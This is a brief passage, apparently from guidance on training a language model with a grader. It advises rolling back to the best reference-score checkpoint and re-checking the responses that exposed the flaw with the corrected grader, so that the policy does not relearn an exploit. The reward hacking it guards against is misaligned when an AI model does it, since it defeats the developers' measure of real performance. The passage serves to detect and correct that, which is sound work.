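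After stopping training, the developer should return to the checkpoint with the best reference score instead of the latest one. Before training resumes, the corrected grader should score the responses that exposed the problem. If it still gives them high marks, the policy will probably relearn the habit.
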